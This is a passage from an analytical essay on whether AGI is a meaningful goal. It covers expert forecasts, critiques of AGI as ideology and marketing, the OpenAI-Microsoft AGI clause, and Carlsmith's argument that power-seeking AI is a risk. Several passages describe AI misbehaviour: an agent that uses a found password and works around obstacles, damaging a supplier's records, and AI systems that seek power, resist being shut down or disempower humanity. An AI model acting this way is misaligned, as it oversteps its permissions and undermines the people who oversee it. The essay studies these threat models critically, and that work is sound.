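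Researchers may also be poor forecasters of their own field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about AI's potential, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) observes that surveys of AGI timelines don't focus on definitions. Yet a change of definition moved the date in AI Impacts' survey by more than half a century.

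The Forecasting Research Institute conducts monthly surveys of a panel of experts that includes computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median expert predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". The experts differed widely about particular achievements. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize) by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent. According to Portfolio, the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

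These answers are about how far AI will get by a given year, so they don't show how many of the experts think AGI is impossible. Even a forecast about AGI itself can leave that open. An expert might give a 70 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, even odds that it arrives by 2060. The chance of AGI by 2060 is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which sounds sceptical. But the 30 percent chance of no AGI before 2100 covers both the possibility that it arrives later and the possibility that it never does.

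In an October 2026 survey, Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether AGI is possible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that four of them (3.9 percent) said that nobody can build AGI, 22.3 percent said that it already exists, and 43.7 percent expected it within five years. Yet 52.4 percent said that it requires a fundamental breakthrough. The last three shares add up to 118.4 percent, so at least 18 percent of the sample thought both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it has arrived or will within five years. Critics overlook this combination of views when they infer from the 76 percent in the AAAI survey that AGI is far away.

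Surveys of this kind show that "unreachable" is a minority view among the researchers who answered, and that people who cite the field's scepticism are mostly citing doubts about dates and methods. The surveys can't prove that AGI is possible, since a majority can be wrong about mathematics or engineering. AI Impacts' newest date of 2042 somewhat weakens the case for threat models that assume AGI by 2030. It has less effect on threat models that need only a few of AGI's abilities, because those abilities may arrive years before machines can do every task better than people.

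### Six traps in aiming at AGI

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the best-developed case for dropping AGI as a goal, leaving aside whether anyone can reach it. They argue that a single distant goal makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They describe six traps that exist throughout AI research and that they think talk of AGI makes worse. In the table, the examples about the podcast, energy and trade unions come from Salvaggio, who co-wrote the paper, and the others come from the paper.

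| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume that they share a goal | On a podcast, the journalist Ezra Klein and the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan went through several definitions of AGI, from doing almost anything a person can do at a computer to replacing people in demanding jobs |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can refute | Researchers described a model's ability to link objects to a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination" |
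| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present a choice of values as a technical matter | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence leaves the social goals behind its definition unexamined |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide which goal wins | The field neglected deep learning for decades while industry bet on expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules |
| Generality debt | People postpone hard decisions because a general system will supposedly make them | Some experts accept rising energy use in the hope that AGI will solve climate change |
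| Normalised exclusion | People with relevant knowledge have no say | Trade unions have little input into AGI, although its developers intend to transform work |

If most of a field can wrongly neglect an approach for decades, as in the deep learning example, the majority that doubts current methods could be wrong, and so could a majority that gave up on AGI.

Generality debt has the clearest connection to safety. A developer who advertises a system for any task can't say what its normal operating conditions are, so can't test it for them the way an engineer tests a bridge for the traffic it will carry. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this point from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. The point is consistent with Majumdar's argument that a guarantee of safe behaviour holds only for a stated distribution of tasks.

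Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state their scientific, engineering and social goals specifically. They should pursue many goals by many routes, which could mean spreading computing power more evenly among approaches. And they should let more disciplines and communities help set the goals, including users, people affected by the results, and workers who label training data.

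Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take seriously the reply that AGI only needs a better definition to serve as a goal. Their example is Morris and colleagues, whose levels of AGI separate disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a version of AGI research that avoids the traps, but they give three reasons for dropping the goal anyway. First, people usually want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, the term has acquired a cultural meaning that encourages hype however carefully researchers define it. Third, if the field wants one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

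The first is a good reason not to make AGI the field's only guiding goal, but a field with many goals could still include it. The second is only a reason to change the word, since a laboratory could stop saying "AGI", announce that it intends to automate every job in a research department, and continue the same work. The third has the problem that people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as about intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do add that researchers know how to study a particular tool's benefit to its users, and that democratic procedures could help to settle the disagreement about what benefits people in general.

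Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are concerned with wasted effort, unreliable science and decisions that leave out the people affected. They do not analyse a threat model in which people lose control of an AI system, and they could be right about all six traps without loss of control being any less likely. The agent in the earlier example caused harm while pursuing "Maintain this company's software", a specific goal that serves a real customer. Spreading computing power among more projects might slow the development of the most capable models, but only as a side effect.

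### Artificial adaptive intelligence

Some critics of AGI want a different goal, such as the superhuman adaptable intelligence that Goldfeder and colleagues propose. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), an independently published monograph, proposes an intermediate goal. A system has artificial adaptive intelligence to the extent that it performs competitively on diverse tasks without a person having to set any hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are choices a developer makes about a model and its training, such as the number of layers or the size of each learning step.

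Kriuk argues that larger models cover more tasks but still depend on people to adapt them. A language model can't turn itself into a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) when that would solve a problem better. He counts even choosing the wording of a prompt as setting a hyperparameter. His four stages begin with narrow systems, followed by automated ones, whose tuning software has settings of its own. Adaptive systems come third, and general systems, which also form their own goals, come last. He acknowledges that no system without hyperparameters exists yet.

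Counting hyperparameters is easier than measuring general intelligence, but the count is easy to manipulate. A developer could fix 50 settings and claim that users have none to tune, even though people still chose all 50. "Competitive performance" and "diverse" tasks also need a standard, so the definition still depends on the choice of tasks that makes AGI hard to measure.

The proposal also has a drawback for safety. Kriuk describes the trend he wants to continue as "the steady removal of the human from the loop of parameter specification". Those human decisions take time and money, but they also give people chances to notice that something is going wrong. A system that redesigns itself for each new problem might no longer resemble the system its developers tested. Threat models in which AI improves AI depend on this kind of automation, so a laboratory that pursued Kriuk's goal instead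 of AGI could make those threats more likely.

### Giving up AGI because it is dangerous

Others want to abandon the goal because they think laboratories might reach it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with large-scale risks from technology, argues for this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He reads the A in AGI as "autonomous" and defines the dangerous kind of system as one that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold falls outside this definition because, although it predicts protein structures far better than people can, it does nothing else and takes no actions of its own. Aguirre wants developers to build powerful tools like AlphaFold and governments to prevent systems that combine all three properties.

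He mainly proposes a legal cap on computation, set at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. He would also impose strict liability on developers whose systems combine all three properties, so they would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved negligence. Inspectors can check a cap on computation by counting chips, whereas nobody agrees on how to measure generality. But computation is only a proxy for ability. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after five years a fixed cap would allow a model that would once have needed 32 times as much computation, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap.

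Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, concentrates on agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it but has no goals to pursue in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to calculate probabilities. The system would keep several theories in play at once and weight each by how well the evidence supports it:

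P(harm | action, data) = Σ_t P(harm | action, t) · P(t | data),

where the sum runs over the theories t.

This calculation could serve as a check on an agent. Suppose the agent is about to use a password it has found. One theory, with a probability of 0.9, is that the company meant the agent to use it, in which case the chance of harm is 1 percent. The other, with a probability of 0.1, is that the password belongs to a supplier, in which case the chance of harm is 50 percent. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or about 6 percent. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 2 percent chance of harm would stop the agent. If the guardrail considered only the more likely theory, it would calculate 1 percent and let the agent continue.

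It is uncertain whether developers can build Scientist AI. The guardrail's reliability is limited by its theories, and it would fail if none of them included the possibility that the password might belong to someone else. A user could also turn the question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most likely achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Scientist AI would therefore need restrictions on its use as well as a safe design.

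Aguirre and Bengio disagree with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues about why AGI is a bad goal, so different evidence could change their minds. A proof that AGI is impossible would remove much of Aguirre's reason for a cap. It would not weaken Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument about the six traps, and might strengthen it, because researchers would be wasting effort on something they could never build.

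### Whether agents would arrive anyway

Abandoning AGI as a goal would do less for safety if companies still built dangerous agents for narrower reasons. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, gave the most detailed account of how very capable AI might develop without a general agent. He pictured a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources. One service translates documents, another designs circuits, and others do AI research, including developing new services. Together they could eventually do anything people wanted, and AI could speed up its own development, without any single system having lasting goals of its own.

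If Drexler is right, a laboratory doesn't need to build a general agent to get AGI's benefits, which removes one argument for taking the risk. He accepted that a person could use AI services to do damage, and that developers could still build general agents if they chose to. His model weakens the assumption that very capable AI must come as one agent with one set of aims.

The writer Gwern Branwen had already given a reason to doubt that AI would remain a tool, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool waits for a person to approve and carry out its suggestions, which slows the work. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, and each takes the AI one second and a human reviewer another 30. The job takes more than eight and a half hours with the reviewer and about 17 minutes without one. A company that removes the reviewer can undercut a competitor that keeps one. Branwen added that an agent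 can learn better because it can choose which experiments to run and which data to collect.

Later events support Branwen on the commercial point. Companies first sold language models as chatbots that answered questions, then connected them to web browsers and command lines so they could act. Drexler's picture has also partly held up, because many of these agents do a limited job and then stop. But limiting an agent's job doesn't necessarily limit the damage it can do, since the software agent had a limited job too.

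Dropping the goal would still remove some of the risk. The laboratories that want AGI pay for the largest training runs, and companies build many of their narrower agents on the resulting models. If those runs stopped, agents would improve more slowly, which would help against threats that require abilities today's models lack. It would help much less against an agent that needs only a stored password and a poorly protected server. Requiring human approval before the agent uses a new password, or running a check like Bengio's on each action, would address that threat directly, and a company could do either while trying to build AGI.

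## Historical and discourse studies: AGI as ideology and as marketing

A laboratory can build profitable agents without aiming at AGI, so some critics ask why AGI became the goal. They answer that it grew out of an ideology, or that it works as advertising. Their evidence comes from books, public statements and contracts, not from tests of AI systems. It may explain why people believe in AGI, or say they do, but it doesn't by itself show what AI systems will be able to do.

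### The claimed descent from eugenics

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the push for AGI descends from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. TESCREAL stands for seven movements: transhumanism, which wants to use technology to enhance people radically; extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement; singularitarianism, which expects an intelligence explosion; cosmism, which combines transhumanism with plans to colonise space; rationalism, which tries to improve reasoning; effective altruism, which uses evidence to do as much good as possible; and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

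The history begins with Francis Galton. According to Jaiswal's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), he and later eugenicists wanted to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Torres explains in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that some 20th-century eugenicists asked why anyone should stop at the best possible humans instead of creating a superior post-human species. This idea became transhumanism. Genetic engineering, and later the prospect of nanotechnology and AI, seemed to offer ways to create such a species within a single generation, and the modern transhumanist movement emerged in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Gebru and Torres see AGI as another attempt to create a superior being.

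Gebru and Torres draw on writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on money and organisations, and historical research on eugenics. Gebru told Truthdig that the link looked direct once she read Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book on AGI and Goertzel's writings on cosmism, because Goertzel wanted AGI in order to create post-humans. Gebru and Torres also collect discriminatory statements by people in these movements, including approving references to Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a noted racist. For financial evidence, they point to billionaires such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz, who together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

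The link between eugenics and transhumanism is well supported. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. In the history *Transhumanism*, the theologian Dürr also finds a "taint of eugenics" in the movement. Present-day transhumanists reply that they want people to choose enhancements freely, but Torres doubts that such a programme would stay voluntary.

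The link between transhumanism and AGI is weaker, because the ambition to build broadly capable machines is older than the modern movement. Good wrote about such machines in 1964 and Minsky in 1970, and Gubrud's paper on military rivalry appeared ten years before Goertzel's book. Gebru says eugenic ideas were present in AI from the start, among the people who named the field. That may be true, but it would be a separate influence that did not come from Goertzel.

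Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these views, but maintain that the ideologies drive the race anyway. To show this, they would need evidence that the race would be slower without the ideologies. The donations are the best such evidence, especially any that paid for research before there was a product to sell. Now that companies can sell the results, many investors would want the same systems even if they knew nothing about the ideologies.

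### Guilt by association

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the label has some use. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, while the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it will probably kill everyone. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future, which an outsider may not notice. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

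Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* makes the same complaint from a sympathiser's perspective. It argues that any large community contains somebody who has said something "despicable or frightening", and that a hostile reader can find the quotation and apply it to everyone else. This objection works against conclusions about individuals but is weaker against the claim that discriminatory attitudes are widespread in a movement. Even so, a list of shocking quotations doesn't establish that claim, because nobody knows how many people the collectors had to read to find them.

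Brennan also says that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, and that their philosophical differences hardly matter. On this view, people who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't think so worry more about climate change. This goes too far, because people who agree about the risk can still disagree about how much to sacrifice to prevent it. Suppose two people agree that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Someone who counts only the 8 billion people now alive expects 80 million deaths. A longtermist who also counts a trillion future people expects a loss of about 10 billion lives, and might accept far greater sacrifices to prevent it.

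The two still agree on the 1 percent. Longtermism affects how much a danger matters, while a threat model describes whether and how it could happen. Rejecting the ideology therefore gives a reason to spend less on preventing the harm, but no reason to think it less likely. Palladium's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* says that new scientific paradigms have "always" come from "kooks on the fringe". That is an exaggeration, and most fringe ideas are wrong, but people still have to examine the arguments to find out which ones.

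### Testing a system for every environment

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history, and this argument is behind what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call generality debt. Gebru and Torres's abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, contrasts systems that have specific applications with "undefined systems like 'AGI'", which nobody can appropriately test for safety.

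A small calculation shows how serious this can be. Suppose testers run an agent through 3,000 randomly chosen situations from its intended use, and it never fails. They can then be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such situations, because with a higher failure rate they would probably have seen a failure. After release, 5 percent of the situations it meets are of kinds the testers never sampled. Nothing in the tests limits the failure rate there, so the most they can guarantee overall is

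0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051,

or about one failure in 20. The real rate may be far lower, but further tests of the intended use can hardly reduce the figure, because nearly all of it comes from the untested 5 percent.

A developer can reply that we also let people work in situations nobody tested them for. A hospital doesn't test a new doctor on every possible patient, but it does restrict what she may do alone. A company can restrict an agent in the same way, for example by denying it access to other companies' servers. Testers can also look for particular dangerous abilities even if they can't list every use. These steps don't prove a general system safe, so a weaker form of the objection still holds, as a reason to limit what such a system can do until testers know more.

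Unlike most criticisms of AGI, this objection makes several threat models more plausible. Gebru and Torres apply it to existing systems, which they call "unscoped and thus unsafe".

### AGI as a sales pitch

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, focus more on what people gain by using the term. They call AGI a vague signifier that brings in private and public money while helping technology companies avoid accountability. Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, promised that AGI was coming "very, very soon" when he announced Stargate, a huge data-centre project, beside Donald Trump. Hanna and Bender also think promises of AGI helped motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives had passed when they wrote. The Senate later rejected the ban.

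Hanna and Bender say that such promises encourage people to hand social problems over to a machine. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, suggested that AI could help solve traffic problems and homelessness. Altman has proposed "universal basic compute", in which everyone would own a share of access to AGI, which implies that computing time could meet people's needs. When readers hear about the promise or threat of AGI, Hanna and Bender advise them to ask which social or political problems the speaker is "papering over".

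That is a reasonable question to ask about a speaker's motives. But Hanna and Bender also make a claim about the technology, that chatbots are good at only one thing, predicting words from other words. This describes how a language model produces text, not how many tasks the text can accomplish. The same models write programs, solve mathematics problems and operate computers, so their range is an empirical question, regardless of what Son said at the press conference.

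In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why enthusiasm for AGI has lasted so long. AGI has no agreed meaning, purpose or date, so its promoters can always revise what they promised and keep raising money. Promoters of a narrowly defined product such as insulin have little room to change their promise if it fails. He calls the enthusiasm for AGI "deep hype", in contrast to ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints. He describes nine uncertainties that sustain deep hype. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it is for, when it will come and what it will earn. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

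He interprets statements and documents from prominent figures such as Altman, Hassabis and Andreessen. He doesn't explain how he selected them, and he used ChatGPT to help find some of his material. Such examples can illustrate a theory but can't show how common the behaviour is. For instance, he says that changing timelines often reflect funding cycles, but his evidence is a series of forecasts mostly from different people. Legg in 2011 gave even odds of AGI by 2028, Amodei in 2024 said it could come as early as 2026, and Hassabis in 2025 pointed to 2030. A better test would follow one person's forecasts over several years and check whether they moved when that person's company needed money.

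Belsunces Gonçalves also makes mistakes. He dates the open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments to six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, but also to 22 March, about eight weeks before the testimony. More seriously, he says AGI is a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", though elsewhere he treats its feasibility as controversial. He also counts both promises of abundance and warnings of extinction as hype, and does the same with both near and distant predicted dates for AGI. If every possible statement about AGI supports the theory, we can't use the theory to tell a sales pitch from an honest forecast.

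He quotes an even blunter claim from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, which in 2024 called AGI "purely a marketing term, disconnected from the research sphere". "Purely" is wrong, because researchers were using the term before anyone could sell a product with it, and Hendrycks and colleagues have since built a set of tests around it. The evidence supports only Gopnik's milder claim that AGI makes a good slogan.

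### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft provide the clearest commercial evidence, because for several years money depended on what they meant by AGI. OpenAI's charter doesn't explain how to measure whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this arrangement through the companies' statements.

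In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an agreement the companies hadn't disclosed contained a more concrete test. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The report relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A narrow system could pass the test by placing advertisements well enough, while a system that could do any job might fail if several companies offered equally good ones and competition drove the price down to cost. But the test doesn't show that OpenAI thought intelligence and profit were the same thing. A contract needs a condition that both sides can check, and accountants can verify profits. The two companies also had opposite interests. If OpenAI declared AGI, it would be freed from obligations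 and Microsoft would lose its rights, so a high threshold protected Microsoft.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a declaration or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process remained the same.

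Two months later the clause apparently disappeared. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Neither company's notice mentions AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about progress that the clause no longer exists, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports its removal as fact. They are very probably right, because a declaration of AGI would change little when the payments and licence have fixed dates, but the notices only summarise the contract.

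This history gives some support to both sides. Two companies wouldn't have tied valuable rights to AGI if they had thought it was only a slogan. Yet they replaced an economic definition with a profit target, then added a panel to judge the result, and finally tied the rights to calendar dates instead. The switch to dates also removed one reason to doubt OpenAI's statements about AGI. When Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the claim no longer seemed to gain OpenAI any rights from Microsoft, though it could still attract customers and investors.

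### Executives who avoid the term

Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was not "a super useful term". According to Belsunces Gonçalves, he has also said that somebody could build AGI and the world would go on mostly as before. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that companies announcing their own AGI milestones were "benchmark hacking", and that he would look for faster economic growth instead.

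In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls AGI an imprecise term and prefers "powerful AI". By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He still forecasts such a system, so his rejection of the term "AGI" doesn't signal lower expectations.

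An executive might avoid the term "AGI" because it confuses people, or because announcing AGI would attract regulators. We can't tell which from the change of vocabulary, and we learn almost nothing from it about what the company's models can do.

### How much an interest should count

Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. To get work, a builder who sells foundation repairs may tell a homeowner that her house is sinking. He may be right, but she would be foolish to trust him as much as a surveyor with nothing to sell.

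The difference can be put in numbers. When someone makes a statement, the odds that it is true change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(says it, if true) / P(says it, if false).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will be able to do the work of a research laboratory within five years. A disinterested expert would make this claim 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent if it were false, so her statement multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the reader's probability to 50 percent. A chief executive who needs investors would make it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent if it were false, so his statement multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to about 27 percent. If he would make the claim whether or not it were true, his statement is not evidence for or against it, and the probability stays at 20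 percent.

Agreement among several people counts for more only if they reach their views separately. Ten independent statements like the chief executive's would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the probability above 90 percent. If nine of the speakers were repeating the tenth, the probability would stay at 27 percent. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people worried about AI form a community whose forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. That is a reason not to count each worried member as a separate witness, but an experiment that a member publishes in enough detail for outsiders to repeat still deserves attention. Other fields also have journals and conferences, and critics of AGI cite one another too.

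The same skepticism has to apply to everyone with something to gain, and companies can gain from warning about AGI as well as from promising it. Gebru and Torres point out that a company can present itself as humanity's protector while selling unsafe products. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that Altman co-founded Worldcoin, which advertises an identity system for the AI age, while his other company is helping to bring that age about. A large company may also welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But these incentives don't explain why Good and Gubrud raised similar concerns when they had no AI product to sell. A company that delays a profitable model on safety grounds, as some did in 2026, also gives stronger evidence of sincere worry than one that only publishes a warning.

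Some people profit from denying the danger. Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies, stands to lose money if governments slow AI down. He has written that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that causing such deaths is a form of murder. Belsunces Gonçalves compares the promoters of AGI to the companies that manufactured doubt about tobacco and climate change, but the comparison fits Andreessen better, since the tobacco companies denied that their product was harmful. LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he too has an interest in saying they are a dead end. Hanna and Bender sell a book called *The AI Con*, though they have far less money at stake than an investor in data centres.

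### Which premises depend on testimony

The discount matters only where a threat model relies on someone's word. Most premises in the software agent example can be checked in other ways.

| Premise | How to check it without trusting an interested party | What still depends on testimony |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can find and exploit security flaws | Outside testers give it software with known flaws | The abilities of models that a company hasn't released |
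| It works around obstacles | Testers lock a file it needs and record what it does | What it did during training and inside the company |
| It can reach the internet and stored passwords | The customer inspects its permissions | What agents inside an AI laboratory can reach |
| Corrupted medical records harm patients | Researchers study past failures of hospital computers | Very little |
| A more capable agent will arrive soon | Forecasters extend measured trends | Unpublished results and claims of coming breakthroughs |

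Outside testing isn't completely independent, because AI companies decide which models testers may use and for how long. The companies also know which results will help sales. Outsiders can still repeat a published test on a released model, but they have no similar way to check an executive's impression that AGI is two years away.

The case for worrying about the software agent would therefore hardly change even if every AI executive were lying about AGI. A threat model that begins inside a laboratory, with AI systems secretly speeding up the design of their successors, depends more on the laboratory's honesty. Outsiders can measure the models it eventually releases, but they mostly rely on its own figures to judge the pace of work inside.

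## Threat models rewritten without the word AGI

The software agent example didn't need the word "AGI", but the harm it described was damaged records at one supplier. Many AI researchers worry that people could permanently lose control of their future to AI systems, which would be a much larger harm. Some arguments that this could happen mention AGI and others avoid it. If we replace the word with the specific abilities each step needs, we can see how much the argument depended on it.

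### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) replaces AGI with his own term, "APS system", for a system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means this model is good enough to show what the system would gain by having power over people and its surroundings.

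Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any objective, so a system whose objectives conflict with ours may have a reason to gain and keep power. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop the people cleaning it up. He divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

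| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some APS systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
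| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions AGI, so a proof that the word is meaningless would not change the probabilities he assigns to them. He says explicitly that a system doesn't have to be AGI to be dangerous in the way he describes. In a footnote, he complains that people use "AGI" to mean human-level AI, a human-like ability to learn, a method of building systems, or just "the special sauce".

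Carlsmith's evidence for the first premise does include a forecast about AGI, from the forecasting site Metaculus, of when the first one would be publicly known. If AGI is ill-defined, that forecast is weaker evidence. But he also cites a model that extrapolates from the human brain and trends in machine learning, and a survey question about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers.

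A critic who says that nobody can build such systems is disputing the first premise. If p is its probability and the others stay the same, then

P(catastrophe) = p × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079p.

Halving p from 65 to 32.5 percent halves the total to 2.6 percent. If p were 10 percent, the total would be 0.8 percent, and Carlsmith would consider it oddly confident to put p any lower. If APS systems were certain to be possible, the total would be 7.9 percent. Faster progress in AI therefore can't by itself explain why he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He must also have become more pessimistic about another premise, or about dangers that the six premises leave out.

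To lower p, the critic has to argue about APS systems, which need only some of the abilities that AGI would.

Blake Richards's view that abilities are separable and Drexler's view that AI could take the form of many bounded services mostly affect the second premise. Carlsmith gives this premise a probability of 80 percent, and doubts it mainly because specialised systems might do the work without planning or strategic awareness. Someone who finds Drexler convincing might lower the probability to 40 percent, which would halve the total. But specialisation alone isn't enough to make the premise false, because Carlsmith allows an APS system to consist of many smaller systems working together. The combined system would also have to lack either planning or strategic awareness.

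The precise total deserves little weight, because it ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent when Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for the premises. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the premises list what has to go wrong, when they could have listed what people have to achieve to be safe. Suppose safety requires three achievements, each with an 80 percent chance of success given the earlier ones. The chance of achieving all three is 0.8^3, or about 51 percent, so the chance of failing is about 49 percent. People will prefer Carlsmith's list if they think safety is the default and the other list if they think danger is, whatever they think of AGI.

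### Whether the replacement terms are clearer

"Advanced capability" is vague too. Carlsmith requires "some set of tasks" without saying how many, so it is unclear whether a system that beats the best hackers but can't persuade anyone qualifies. He admits the standard is imprecise and adds that the skills that bring power change as society and technology change. For example, hacking brings more power in a country whose banks and power stations are online.

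He deliberately set the bar low enough to include systems that might not be very threatening, and he doubts that any threshold would separate all the dangerous systems from the harmless ones. A stricter reading would make the first premise less probable and the fifth more probable, because stronger systems are harder to build and harder to stop. A looser reading would do the opposite. If it raised the first premise from 65 to 90 percent and lowered the fifth from 40 to 29 percent, the total would be 5.2 percent, almost the same as before.

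Vagueness does more harm if someone switches readings partway through. If they take 90 percent for the first premise from the looser reading and 40 percent for the fifth from the stricter one, the result is 7.1 percent, which is wrong on both readings. An argument about AGI can go wrong in the same way if "AGI" refers to today's chatbots in the part about its arrival and to superintelligence in the part about its dangers.

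Strategic awareness also comes in degrees. Carlsmith's rough standard is that a system can predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and that it uses these predictions in its plans. AlphaGo doesn't meet this standard because its model of the world contains only a Go board. A language model that could make these predictions but never used them in planning wouldn't meet it either.

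Agentic planning may be the weakest of the three concepts. Carlsmith counts MuZero, a program that plans its moves using a learned model of the game, as an agentic planner, but not a thermostat. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft over long periods, really plans or only behaves as if it did. He thinks confusion about concepts like this is one of the most likely ways the argument could mislead.

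His terms are still an improvement on "AGI" for this purpose. Rival definitions of AGI measure different things, whereas people who disagree about strategic awareness mostly disagree about how much of it is enough. Testers can also examine each property separately. If they found that an agent was excellent at hacking but poor at predicting how people would respond to it, a company would know which precautions it needs.

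### An argument that does use the word

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks Carlsmith's argument into narrower claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This knowledge is also central to a paper that does use the word "AGI".

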